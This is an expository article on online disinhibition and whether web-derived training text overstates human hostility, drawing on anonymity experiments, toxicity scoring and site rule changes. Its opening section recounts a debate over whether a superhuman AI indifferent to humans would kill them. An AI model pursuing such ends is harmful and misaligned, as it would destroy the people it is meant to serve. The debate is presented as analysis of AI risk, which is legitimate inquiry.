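# Online disinhibition and whether web text overstates human hostility

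## What it would mean for web text to overstate hostility

Online disinhibition is people's tendency to show less restraint online than they do face to face. The psychologist John Suler, who set out a theory of it in 2004, called it toxic when it makes people more hostile and benign when it makes them more candid or kind. People tend to focus on the toxic kind, believing that others write hostile things online that they would not say in person. This belief matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely on web text. If people are more hostile in that text than in the rest of their lives, a model learns about human beings from a sample that overstates their hostility.

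Some writers hope that an AI that learns from human text will pick up some kindness toward people, while others reply that the same text carries hostility. Both views appear in the comments under Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a superhuman AI indifferent to people would kill them while putting energy and matter to other uses. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, doubted the indifference. He guessed that killing everyone might gain such an AI a billionth of its resources or less, and he saw many plausible ways for it to care at least that much about the civilisation that created it. One, he said in a separate exchange with Soares, is that developers train models to imitate humans closely, and humans show some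 kindness. Another commenter under Soares's post also noted that people are the "entire training corpus" of young AIs, but expected those AIs to treat humanity at first as colonisers treated indigenous societies. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed the hope again in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that human preferences include "spite and vengeance", and that an AI that absorbed preferences from its surroundings, with no bias toward the ones people speak fondly of, would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, still expressed this hope, with a comparison to Adam Smith's spectator, who learns through experience.

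Soares doubts that models take on the character of their training text. When a commenter asked why current language models, which seem to care about people, did not count against his view, he answered that skill at predicting how a caring person sounds is weak evidence that the system cares. The commenter objected that later training biases a model toward some kinds of text, and that this bias is a way of valuing those kinds. They disagree about how training text shapes a model's motives, and even a corpus full of kindness would not settle that. But anyone who expects models to take on the character of their text needs to know what the text contains and how fairly it represents human conduct.

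### From web pages to a model

A training corpus is the body of text on which a developer first trains a language model. Much of it comes from crawlers, programs that move between web pages and copy their contents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), developers then clean this text, often by filtering out harmful content, deleting duplicates and adjusting the balance of topics and sources, so the corpus differs from the web. It also includes books, code repositories and archives, and totals hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026).

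A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and predicts text. During pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. This penalty is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose the words "you are such a" occur 1,000 times, followed by "fool" 30 times and "darling" 50 times, and nothing in the surrounding text separates the cases. The model does best by giving "fool" 3% and "darling" 5%. Its predictions therefore depend on how much hostile text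 the corpus contains, not just on whether it contains any.

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Bengio and colleagues describe two of the main methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that fit human preferences and penalises the rest. The chatbots that the public uses have nearly always been through post-training. A chatbot's politeness is therefore poor evidence about its pre-training text, since a polite assistant could be built from a base model trained on a great deal of abuse.

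### Hostility, incivility and toxicity scores

Hostility means words or acts meant to insult, threaten, demean or hurt another person. Incivility is broader and includes any rude or disrespectful expression. Someone who swears at a colleague's dull proposal is uncivil but may intend no harm to the colleague. The difference is intent, which readers often have to guess when a comment comes from a stranger. Text can also describe hostility without being hostile, as a calm history of a massacre does.

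Nobody can read a trillion tokens and judge the intent behind each sentence, so researchers mostly rely on a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a text rude or hateful. Perspective, a free tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is widely used for this. In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, its makers define a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition is close to incivility, and it depends on the reader's likely reaction rather than the writer's intent. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, identity attacks, profanity and some other attributes. The first three are closer to measuring hostility than the overall toxicity score is, and the profanity score is further from it.

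Two findings suggest that toxicity scores can differ from actual hostility. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% chance of being toxic, but only 3% when the speaker was "a French man". Neither sentence is hostile to anyone. Scores are also meant to predict how readers will react, and readers differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. A single score has to average over these differences, and the share of text counted as "toxic" also depends on the cut-off a researcher picks.

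Comparisons over time will soon get harder too. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, from Perspective's makers, says the tool will stay in service only until December 31, 2026. Researchers who want to extend a series of Perspective scores after that date will need another classifier, so a change in the measured share could come from the new tool rather than from the text.

### People, acts and words

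Even with a perfect measure of hostility, the question "How hostile are people?" has at least three answers: the share of people who are ever hostile, the share of people's acts that are hostile, and the share of their written words that are hostile. These shares can differ greatly.

Suppose a forum has 100 members who post 10,000 comments in a year. Twenty members post at least one hostile comment, and together they post 200. The share of hostile people is 20%, and the share of hostile comments is 2%. If the hostile comments average 15 words and the others average 60, the hostile ones contain 3,000 of the forum's 591,000 words, or about 0.5%. If the hostile comments averaged 120 words instead, that share would be about 3.9%, with the same people and number of hostile comments. A newspaper that reported that one member in five is abusive and a forum owner who replied that 98% of comments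 are fine would both be right.

For a language model, the relevant measure is the share of words that are hostile, because the model learns token by token. Kind people who write nothing add nothing to the corpus. The share of people who are ever hostile is a natural measure of human character, but a poor guide to the text a model learns from. Many arguments about how hostile the web is probably confuse these measures.

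### The skew ratio

Let H be the hostile share of the words in a training corpus, and h the average person's hostile share of offline talk. The skew ratio is H divided by h. A ratio of 1 means that the corpus is as hostile as ordinary talk, a ratio of 3 that it is three times as hostile, and a ratio below 1 that the corpus is milder than people are. The path from h to H has three steps:

H = h × D × S × C, and so H/h = D × S × C

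D is the change in the average person's hostile share when they go online. Online disinhibition concerns this factor, which compares the same people offline and online.

S is the effect of weighting people by how much they write. Everyone has equal weight in an average over people, but in a body of text, a person who writes a million words has a thousand times the weight of one who writes a thousand.

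C is the effect of which pages a crawler reaches, what the developer filters out, and how much text from books and code the developer adds.

The equation is bookkeeping and holds whatever the facts are. Write o for the average person's hostile share online, and P for the hostile share of everything that people write online. Then D = o/h, S = P/o and C = H/P, and when one multiplies the three, o and P cancel. (For someone who never writes online, o has to stand for what that person would write. Such people count toward D and get zero weight in P.) The factor S has a useful second form. If w is the number of words a person writes online and s is that person's hostile share online, then

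S = 1 + cov(w, s) / (mean of w × mean of s)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. S exceeds 1 exactly when heavy writers tend to be more hostile per word than light ones. If they tend to be milder, S falls below 1.

An invented population of three shows how much the factors can vary. Offline, Ann speaks 2 hostile words per 1,000, Ben 4 and Cal 6, so h is 4 per 1,000. Online, Ann's and Ben's rates stay the same and Cal's doubles to 12, which raises the average to 6 and makes D 1.5. Cal also writes 4,000 words while Ann and Ben write 1,000 each, so the hostile share of all their text is 9 per 1,000 and S is also 1.5. Unfiltered, the corpus would be 2.25 times as hostile as the three are offline. If a developer then filters the text down to 3 hostile words per 1,000, C is one third and the corpus is less hostile than the three are offline.

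With every condition reversed, going online calms all three people, Ann to 1 hostile word per 1,000, Ben to 2 and Cal to 3. Ann, the mildest, writes 4,000 words, and Ben and Cal write 1,000 each. Ann and Ben write only in private chats, which no crawler reaches, so the corpus consists of Cal's public posts.

| Quantity | Cal writes most, and a filter cleans the text | Ann writes most, and only Cal posts in public |
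|---|---|---|
| Offline average, h (per 1,000 words) | 4 | 4 |
| Online average, o (per 1,000 words) | 6 | 2 |
| D = o/h | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All online text, P (per 1,000 words) | 9 | 1.5 |
| S = P/o | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Corpus, H (per 1,000 words) | 3 | 3 |
| C = H/P | 1/3 | 2 |
| Skew ratio, H/h | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The skew ratio is the same in both columns, even though each factor is above 1 in one and below 1 in the other. We therefore can't tell from a measured ratio whether the internet makes people nastier. Nor would solid evidence that people grow more hostile online settle whether a corpus overstates hostility. Comparing a typical web comment with a typical conversation measures D × S, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to attribute the whole difference to disinhibition. The part due to S may come from a few prolific writers whom the internet did not change at all.

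The cancellation works only if D, S and C refer to the same people and the same measure of hostility. Real estimates come from studies that share neither, such as an experiment on students, a count of one site's comments and an audit of one corpus, so their product is a rough estimate at best. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of as much as eight.

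Classifier errors also distort the ratio. Hostile language is rare in most settings, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false detections than true ones. If the true hostile shares were 0.2% offline and 0.4% in a corpus, the skew ratio would be 2. A classifier that caught every hostile passage but also flagged 1% of harmless ones would report shares of about 1.2% and 1.4%, a ratio of less than 1.2. Equal false-alarm rates pull the ratio toward 1, but unequal rates can raise or lower it. Unequal rates are a real risk here because a classifier trained on written comments may mistake affectionate insults between friends in conversation for hostility.

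The ratio also compares only words. Much offline hostility is wordless, such as a shove, a slammed door, or leaving a colleague out of lunch. Offline kindness is often wordless too, and someone sitting up all night with a sick friend may say very little. A corpus with a skew ratio of 1 would therefore match how people talk, but could still be a poor guide to how they treat one another.

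## How being online changes what one person writes

The cleanest way to measure D would be to record the same people talking offline and writing online, for long enough to catch rare hostile remarks in both settings. Psychologists have mostly relied instead on theories of why people become less inhibited online, laboratory chats in which they vary individual features of the medium, and surveys in which people report their own behaviour.

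### Suler's six factors

In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, Suler (2004) named six features of online life that loosen restraint. The article is a work of theory that draws on observation and psychoanalytic ideas and reports no experiment.

Anonymity lets people separate what they do online from the rest of their lives, which Suler called dissociative anonymity. A man who insults strangers under an invented username does not have to answer for it at work or at home, and he may persuade himself that the insults "aren't me at all". Invisibility differs because it also affects people who know each other well. Two colleagues who quarrel by email cannot see the frown that would have stopped a harsh sentence halfway. Suler compared this to psychoanalysts sitting behind their patients, who talk more freely when they cannot see the analyst's face.

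Asynchronicity means that replies come after a delay, perhaps of days. Someone can post a furious message and never read the answers, which the psychotherapist Kali Munro called an "emotional hit and run". In conversation, the other person's reactions would steer the speaker back toward ordinary manners every few seconds.

In solipsistic introjection, a reader imagines a voice and a character for a stranger she has never heard speak. If a curt message about a spelling mistake reminds her of her critical father, she may hear his voice in it and answer him. The exchange then seems to take place inside her own head, where people say things they would never say aloud. In dissociative imagination, people treat the online world as a make-believe place with its own rules. Someone who betrays and taunts other players as a pirate in a fantasy game may go on taunting them in the game's forum, and feel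 that none of it counts once the computer is off.

Suler's remaining factor is the minimisation of status and authority. Text hides the dress, office and body language that convey authority, so a student who would never contradict a professor in a lecture hall may tell her in a forum that she is plainly wrong.

Suler divided online disinhibition into benign and toxic kinds. Benign disinhibition includes revealing secret fears and wishes and being unusually generous to others. Toxic disinhibition includes rude language, harsh criticism, hatred and threats, but also visits to violent or pornographic sites by people who would avoid such places offline. Those visits leave no hostile text, so only part of toxic disinhibition can appear in a corpus. Suler also acknowledged that the two kinds can be hard to separate. People who confide in each other too quickly by email may later feel exposed, and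 behavior that one online group considers antisocial may be proper in another.

This breadth makes the theory hard to test. Six factors that interact, vary in strength from person to person and can release either cruelty or kindness will fit almost any result. An experimenter who finds no hostility in a chat can always conclude that the factors were weak there or the participants unusually calm. By 2016, Suler's list had grown to eight factors. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect, 20 Years Later* (2016), he wrote that very few experiments had demonstrated the effect, even though everyone seems to recognise it. He also stressed that some people change a great deal online and some not at all, while people who distrust the internet hold back more there than in person. He declined several requests from lawyers to testify that disinhibition had overpowered a client who had made sexual advances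 online to what seemed to be an underage girl.

### Whether the online self is the true one

Many people believe that a drunk man who insults his brother-in-law is saying what he has thought all along, and they reason the same way about people who are hostile online. If they were right, a corpus more hostile than offline talk would accurately record what people feel, because everyday politeness would be hiding their hostility.

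Suler rejected the inference that people reveal their true selves online. Aggression is a basic part of personality, he argued, but so are the defences that hold it in check. If a woman holds back her anger at work and vents it in a forum, neither behaviour is more truly her. Suler described "constellations" of feeling, memory and thought that go with particular settings. Guilt and anxiety may belong to the in-person constellation and be missing from the online one. He also doubted that people have a single online self, since email, chat and games bring out different sides of them.

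The dispute over whether people show their true selves online is partly about words, because nobody has a test for which self is true. Whichever it is, predicting how people will treat one another in person requires evidence from in-person encounters, and a forum is a poor substitute. People who write in online groups are also under pressure from the group. This weakens a possible defense of the true-self view, that people show what they want once they have nothing to fear, because that defense holds only if being online removes pressures without adding new ones.

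### Hoods, uniforms and group norms

The older explanation of cruelty under anonymity is deindividuation. Vilanova, Beria and colleagues (2017), in *Deindividuation*, describe it as a situation in which people acting in groups do not see themselves as individuals, which makes it easier for them to break norms. The idea comes from Gustave Le Bon's writing on crowds, and the psychologist Philip Zimbardo published its best-known demonstration in 1969. He asked female students to give electric shocks to people secretly working with him. Students wearing oversized coats and hoods gave longer shocks than those wearing normal clothes and name tags.

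Later results were less consistent. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, describe a second study in which identifiable soldiers gave longer shocks than anonymous ones. In 1979 Johnson and Downing dressed some participants in nurses' uniforms and others in Ku Klux Klan robes, and the "nurses" gave fewer shocks. Participants dressed as nurses seem to have adopted a nurse's standards. According to Simply Psychology's *Deindividuation in Psychology*, Zimbardo had stressed that deindividuated people could also act kindly, although his research was on cruelty.

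Psychologists responded with the social identity model of deindividuation effects, in which each person has an individual identity and many shared ones, such as student, nurse or football supporter. When people cannot see how the members of a group differ, their shared identity would become more prominent and they would follow the group's norms more closely. Anonymous people would thus replace their own standards with the group's, rather than simply lose them as in the older account. Anonymity should therefore make a member of a forum for bereaved parents gentler than usual and a member of a forum for mocking celebrities crueller.

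This would put a person's D above or below 1, depending on the forum. Suppose a woman uses 4 hostile words per 1,000 offline, and anonymity moves her a fifth of the way toward the norm of whatever forum she joins. In a forum with a norm of 14, her rate rises to 6 and her personal D is 1.5. In a forum with a norm of 1, her rate falls to 3.4 and her D is 0.85.

Huang and Li tested the model by pooling 23 correlations from 13 articles on online settings, with a total sample of 2,042. The average correlation between anonymity and conformity to the group's norm was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.24. If half the participants in a study were anonymous, this correlation would mean that the typical anonymous participant conformed more than about 63% of identified participants did, compared with 50% if anonymity had no effect. The individual correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.76,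 and sampling error accounted for only about a quarter of their variance, so the studies also differed for reasons other than chance.

The kind of anonymity explained part of the difference. The average correlation was 0.33 when participants could not see pictures of one another, but only 0.05 when they sat in separate rooms and 0.04 when they knew nothing of each other's hobbies and favourite films. Neither of the last two figures differs reliably from zero. Knowing that a rival group existed also seemed to matter, since the average was 0.22 in studies with such a group and 0.10 in those without.

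None of these correlations measures hostility. In several of the studies, conformity meant that people's opinions shifted toward the group's view after a discussion. Huang and Li's result therefore supports the claim that people who cannot see each other are somewhat more receptive to a group, but it doesn't show whether groups on the web mostly reward insults or good manners.

### Experiments with chat

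People often use "online anonymity" to cover several different conditions. A writer may not know who the other person is, may not be able to see them, or may see them without making eye contact. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, tried to separate the effects of these conditions. They had 142 students at two Israeli institutions discuss a dilemma in random pairs by text chat and look for a solution both could accept. The pairs were divided among all eight combinations of anonymous or not, visible or not, and in eye contact or not. According to Moyer's *Eye Contact Quells Online Hostility*, some students saw their partner's body from the side through a webcam, and some had to keep near-constant eye contact through a close-up camera on top of the screen. The researchers measured flaming, meaning hostile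 expressions such as insults, swearing and threats, using the students' own reports, judges' ratings of the transcripts and an analysis of the text.

Lack of eye contact had a significant effect (F = 3.02, p < 0.01), but anonymity and invisibility by themselves did not, although Lapidot-Lefler and Barak had predicted that anonymity would matter most. Lack of eye contact also interacted with anonymity (F = 2.09, p < 0.05), so the effect of one depended on the other. Moyer reports that students were twice as likely to be hostile when they could not see each other's eyes. Even anonymous students who could see only their partner's eyes rarely made threats. This would fit the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that people turn more hostile online because human psychology is suited to face-to-face contact.

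The experiment was small for its design, with 71 pairs split across eight conditions, or about nine pairs in each, so one furious quarrel could shift a result. Everyone was typing, so the doubling compares one kind of online chat with another. It would equal D only if a camera trained on the eyes restrained people exactly as much as sitting across a table does. The doubling also refers to how likely a person was to be hostile, whereas D refers to the hostile share of their words.

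Experiments comparing text with face-to-face talk have produced conflicting results, as Lapidot-Lefler and Barak's review of earlier work shows. In 1984 Kiesler and colleagues had people argue over moral dilemmas and found more flaming by computer than in person. In 2000 Castellá and colleagues also found more flaming in text than face to face or by video, although it was rare overall. But in 2001 Douglas and McGarty found that people flamed more when others could see their name or address than when they were anonymous or face to face. Perhaps those writers were writing for an audience they expected to approve, which the social identity model could explain more easily than deindividuation could.

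*How Different Discussion Formats Shape Political Disagreement Between Citizens* reports a much larger experiment, in which researchers matched 946 Danish citizens into pairs with opposing political views. They randomly assigned each pair to discuss immigration and unemployment benefits by text chat or face-to-face video. Hostile language was virtually absent in both formats, and participants in both held less hostile views of their political opponents afterwards. But those who used video liked their partners more, felt closer to them and were more willing to have such a discussion again than those who used text.

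The Danish experiment compared text chat with video, which is also online, so it isolates the effect of losing faces and voices. That loss is a large part of what Suler described, and it did not make these people hostile. But hostility was so rare that its rates in the two formats are hard to compare. If one such discussion in 200 turned hostile over video and twice as many did by chat, the researchers could expect about one hostile discussion over video and two by chat, with about 236 pairs in each format. A difference that small could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text does not usually make political opponents hostile, but only weak evidence about whether it doubles a very low rate of hostility.

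Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes (2020), in *Online Social Regulation*, provoked their participants more. They brought 96 Dutch students into the laboratory in groups of three and added a fourth member to each group who was secretly working for them. Each group discussed statements such as "No more mosques should be built in the Netherlands", both face to face and by text chat, under pseudonyms. Once at least two students agreed on a view, usually a left-wing one, the fourth member contradicted them from the right and stuck to her position. The researchers then coded the students' replies.

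The coders found no hostile language, swearing or name-calling in either format, and no significant difference in how much disagreement people expressed. The replies did differ in style. Face-to-face remarks connected better to the ones before them, averaging 2.52 on a three-point scale against 1.63 for chat, since people who type at the same time easily talk past each other. Chat was clearer, scoring 3.89 on a five-point scale against 3.02 for face-to-face talk. One student, speaking face to face, disagreed with a statement about women in top jobs but hedged repeatedly with "maybe" and "a little bit", while another, in chat, began with "I don't agree with it."

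This bluntness affected how the students saw each other. They rated their partners as less careful and polite in chat than face to face, 3.83 out of 5 against 4.08, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They rated their own care in choosing words almost the same in both, 4.10 and 4.12. They also felt more ignored in chat and believed that the group agreed less, although their private opinions had not diverged. Roos and colleagues suggest that people blame their partners' characters for bluntness that the medium causes in everyone, and that some online disinhibition exists only in the reader's perception. Self-ratings alone would be weak support for this, because rude people often don't notice their own rudeness, but the coders' finding also supports it.

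If they are right, the answer can depend on which measure a researcher chooses. Toxicity scores track readers' reactions, so a person who drops "maybe" and "sort of" online could score higher without being any more hostile. D for incivility would then exceed D for hostility. This difference may not last, however, because Roos and colleagues note that in a less friendly setting people who feel ignored might retaliate, and a misreading could start a real quarrel.

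The sample limits how widely the finding applies. Most of the participants were young women, and all were students whom the researchers expected to want a pleasant discussion. Thirty-two peaceful chats are also too few to rule out a fair amount of hostility. If 9% of such chats turned hostile, a set of 32 would still contain no hostile chats about one time in twenty.

*Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication* gives a less favourable account of online text, reporting that later research has confirmed that many of the features Suler listed increase uncivil behaviour. The two accounts are compatible, because a lack of eye contact can make people curter, and occasionally abusive, in a heated exchange, while most exchanges stay civil with or without eye contact.

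### Surveys of cyberbullying

Surveys ask people about their lives outside the laboratory. In *Online Media Characteristics of Cyberbullying*, Ma and Zhang pooled 97 of these and similar studies, published between 2004 and 2025, with 248,316 participants. They related six characteristics of people's media use to how much those people bullied others online. Bullying was more common among people who spent longer online, saw more violent or sexually explicit content, or thought themselves more anonymous, and perceived anonymity had the strongest association of the six. Bullying was less common among people with more media literacy, and exposure to kind and helpful content had no significant association with it.

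Such a link may support Suler, but the causation could also run the other way. A boy who already torments a classmate has a reason to open a second account under a false name, and he will then truthfully report that he feels anonymous. A third factor could also explain both answers. *Bullying in the digital age*, an earlier meta-analysis of research on young people, found that online bullying was most strongly associated with the belief that aggression is normal and with moral disengagement, the habit of excusing one's own bad conduct. Someone with that habit may also be quick to assume that nobody will trace him. Differences in honesty could create a correlation too, since a frank teenager admits both to hiding his name and to sending the messages. Having a quarter of a million participants reduces random error but does not solve any of these problems.

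*Cyberbullying as a Learned Behavior* reviews longitudinal studies that also link perceived anonymity with cyberbullying. These offer slightly stronger evidence that anonymity contributes to bullying, because if the sense of anonymity comes first, later bullying cannot have caused it. However, a lasting trait such as callousness could still cause both.

Surveys also suggest that being online affects some people more than others. *Why individuals with trait anger and revenge motivation* found that angry people bullied more only if they also scored high on toxic disinhibition. The standardised coefficient was 0.32 for high scorers and −0.02 for low scorers. This fits Suler's idea that the internet's effect depends on a person's existing traits. The finding may be partly circular, because admitting to being nastier online is close to admitting to bullying.

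The correlations compare different people, whereas D compares each person online with the same person offline, so even a proven causal link would not give us D. Suppose the angriest pupils in a school feel the most anonymous and send the most abuse online, and are just as abusive in the playground. The survey would show a strong correlation between anonymity and online bullying, but D would be 1.

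### Candour and kindness

Benign disinhibition has received less attention, but the evidence for part of it is about as good. Researchers who pooled 14 studies found an average correlation of 0.184 between anonymity and self-disclosure online. In a study with equal numbers of anonymous and identified people, that would mean the typical anonymous person disclosed more than about 65% of the identified people did. Results varied widely between studies, and neither the type of anonymity nor the measure of disclosure explained why. In one analysis of personal blogs, Hollenbaugh and Everett found that anonymous writers disclosed less.

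The effect also predates the web. In 1973 Gergen, Gergen and Barton put some people in a dark padded room and others in a lit one. Those in the dark behaved with less restraint, and the researchers concluded that not being seen had freed them to show their feelings, whether aggressive or affectionate. Thirty years later, Tourangeau and colleagues similarly found that people taking an online survey were less willing to answer sensitive questions when the page showed a photograph of the interviewer.

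The same conditions did not make students kinder overall in *The benign online disinhibition effect*, where Lapidot-Lefler and Barak reused their eight-condition design with 144 students. Each pair decided by chat which of nine fictional patients should receive a kidney, and then which of the two partners should have it if both needed one. Students without eye contact scored higher on self-disclosure than those with it, 58.6 against 52.6. Their kindness scores, based on offers of help, compliments and a friendly tone, were nearly the same, 10.1 against 10.2. Anonymity and invisibility did not significantly change the overall kindness score either.

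Both halves of that result need caution. When the researchers tested all their measures of self-disclosure together, none of the three factors had a significant effect, so the gain in candour is only suggestive. The kindness test may have been too hard to pass, because the instructions told each student to persuade the partner to give way in a contest over a kidney, which probably discouraged generosity. The "identified" students also received fictional names and addresses, so they are unlikely to have felt exposed.

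The web may therefore overstate candour. A man might describe his gambling debts to a support forum but never mention them to a colleague of ten years, so the forum's readers would think people far more open than his colleague does. It is less clear whether the web overstates kindness. Suler described people going out of their way to help others online, but students in the laboratory did not become kinder when names and faces were hidden, and the Danish pairs warmed to each other more over video than by text. The web could still overstate kindness because it gives people more chances to help. Few people meet a stranger who needs help with a spreadsheet on their way to work, but a forum user can find several every evening.

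If the web raises kindness along with hostility, counting only insults will mislead. Suppose that someone uses 4 hostile words and 40 kind ones per 1,000 words of offline talk, and 6 hostile words and 60 kind ones per 1,000 words online. D for hostility is 1.5, yet kind words still outnumber hostile ones by ten to one. Neutral words fall from 956 to 934 per 1,000.

### What the evidence allows for D

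Because D is an average, it can stay modest even when some people change a lot. Suppose 100 people each speak 4 hostile words per 1,000 offline. Online, ten of them triple their rate to 12, twenty who distrust the internet halve theirs to 2, and seventy stay the same. The new average is 4.4, so D is 1.1. Someone who judged by the ten would think that being online makes people much more hostile.

The case for a D above 1 is strongest for arguments between strangers. Several older experiments found more flaming in text than face to face, and the doubling Moyer reports when eyes are hidden gives a rough idea of how large one part of the effect could be. The Danish and Dutch experiments suggest a D closer to 1, though both are too small to rule out a doubling of something so rare. For this kind of writing, a D between 1 and 2 is a reasonable guess for ordinary people on fairly good behaviour.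 If the social identity model is right, D should be higher in groups that enjoy cruelty and could fall below 1 in groups that forbid it.

D is probably closer to 1 for all the writing that an average person does online. Much of that writing is messages to family, friends and colleagues, who know who sent them and will see the sender again soon. Invisibility and delay still apply to these messages, but anonymity does not. Crawlers seldom reach them, so public pages could be more hostile than people's online writing as a whole. That difference is part of C in the equation.

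Laboratory chats last minutes, and the participants have agreed to let researchers read every word. Websites that change their rules on names offer a stronger test of anonymity's effects, because their users have had years to get used to the site and are not writing for researchers.

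## What happens when sites change their rules on names

Comparing websites that allow anonymity with ones that require names is an unreliable way to measure what anonymity does. When Arthur Santana of the University of Houston compared American newspaper sites, he found vulgar, racist, profane or hateful language in 53% of anonymous comments, according to Campus Technology's *U Houston Research* (2014), and in about 29% of comments under real names. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, found the reverse on 26 Korean news sites during the 2012 election campaign, where 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling on sites that checked users' identities, against 11.5% on sites that did not. Differences in the sites' readers, topics and moderators could account for either gap.

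When a site changes its rules, most of its readers and topics stay the same, so a sudden change in tone is more likely to come from the rules. But an election may end in the same month, or a site that wants cleaner comments may also hire more moderators. People may also leave. Suppose ten of a forum's 1,000 members write all of its abuse, and a new rule drives them away. The abuse disappears, although nobody has become more polite. The rule has changed S, by changing who writes, but not D. Researchers can check for this by following the members who stay. They can also look at the same months in another year to see whether the tone usually changes then.

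### Throwaway accounts and lasting pseudonyms at the Huffington Post

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its rules twice. Until December 2013, anyone could comment under any name, and users blocked by moderators could open another account. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook, but still let them comment under invented names. In June 2014, it switched to Facebook's commenting system, which displayed the name and picture from each user's Facebook profile.

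The site allowed invented names both before and after December 2013, so most people would call it anonymous in both periods. In *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two periods by durability, meaning how hard it is to swap one identity for another. The owner of a throwaway account can insult someone, get banned and be back in five minutes. A lasting pseudonym also hides its owner's legal name from other readers, but it builds up a reputation. A woman who has posted on a gardening forum under the same nickname for six years would lose her standing there if she started abusing people. Real names add what Moore and colleagues call connectedness, because her employer and cousins could then find her comments too.

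Researchers collected more than 45 million comments from 2013 to 2015 and scored them for cognitive complexity, a measure of how elaborately people reason. The score rises with long words, causal words such as "because" and tentative words such as "perhaps", and falls with negations and expressions of certainty such as "absolutely". Average scores were highest in the middle period, when users had lasting pseudonyms. Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after authentication began, the score rose by 0.24 points. For comparison, speakers from government and opposition parties in the Swiss parliament differ by 0.32.

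Scores fell again after the move to Facebook names, but this is weaker evidence about names than it seems. Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 people through the move, and these people already used their Facebook pictures on the site, so they had little anonymity left to lose. The move also meant their comments could appear on their friends' Facebook pages, and Moore and colleagues suspect that people argue less carefully when they write for friends.

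Cognitive complexity also doesn't measure hostility. "You should perhaps resign, because your incompetence is endangering everybody" would score higher than "Lovely photo, thanks!" Moore and colleagues say they would not infer respectful conduct from the scores. The study therefore can't show whether people were ruder under their Facebook names than under pseudonyms, even though the headline of Moore (2021), in *Online anonymity*, is that stable pseudonyms "create a more civil environment" than real names.

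The evidence on rudeness comes from the end of throwaway accounts. Moore reports that swearing and offensive terms fell significantly once users had to authenticate, and that people who stayed on the site used cleaner language than before. The departure of the worst offenders cannot explain why those who stayed swore less, but a change in moderation might. The site used human moderators and software throughout, and the researchers do not know how its policies changed. If the software began to delete more swearing, the same people would appear to have cleaned up their language.

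TechCrunch, a technology news site, provides a more direct test of real names because it switched to Facebook comments in March 2011. In *The Impact of Anonymity in Online Communities*, Omernick and Sood compared about 195,000 comments from before the switch with 295,000 from after it, and found that swear words and anger words made up a smaller share of the text afterwards. But before the switch, when users could choose how to identify themselves, those with pseudonyms swore less than those with no account, and those who gave their real names did not differ significantly from either group. Each set of comments also covers more than a year, so part of the fall could come from a change in who was commenting.

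### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007 South Korea began to require its largest websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. Readers could still see only a pseudonym, but the authorities could trace the writer, and online libel carried up to three years in prison. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, studied a pseudonymous political forum on a large web portal. They counted the posts that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same around the end of July 2006 as a control.

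| Share of posts with a swear word | 2007, before and after the law | 2006, same periods, no law |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 5.2% → 3.7% | 6.0% → 6.7% |
| Users with 16 or more posts a month | 2.1% → 1.0% | 3.6% → 4.1% |
| Users with one post a month | 19.0% → 16.1% | 23.8% → 23.3% |

If swearing had risen in 2007 at the same rate as in 2006, its share after the law would have been about 5.8%. The actual share was roughly a third lower than that. Among the heaviest posters it halved. The fall also lasted, from 5.6% in the six months before the law to 3.3% in the six months after. Posts with slanderous expressions, such as a vulgar nickname for the president, fell less, from 31.2% to about 28% in the 60-day comparison. (Cho and Kim print 22.7% for the later figure, but their numbers for the separate groups of users imply about 28%.)

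The results for individuals are less encouraging. Of 199 people who had sworn on the forum in the month before the law, 31.7% swore again in the month after it. The figure for 2006 was 30.2%, so the law did not noticeably stop people who were already swearing, though some may have sworn less often. Cho and Kim's regression suggests that heavy posters became more likely to swear again, but it compares heavy posters in 2007 with posters of every kind in 2006. Someone who writes 50 posts has more chances to swear than someone who writes one.

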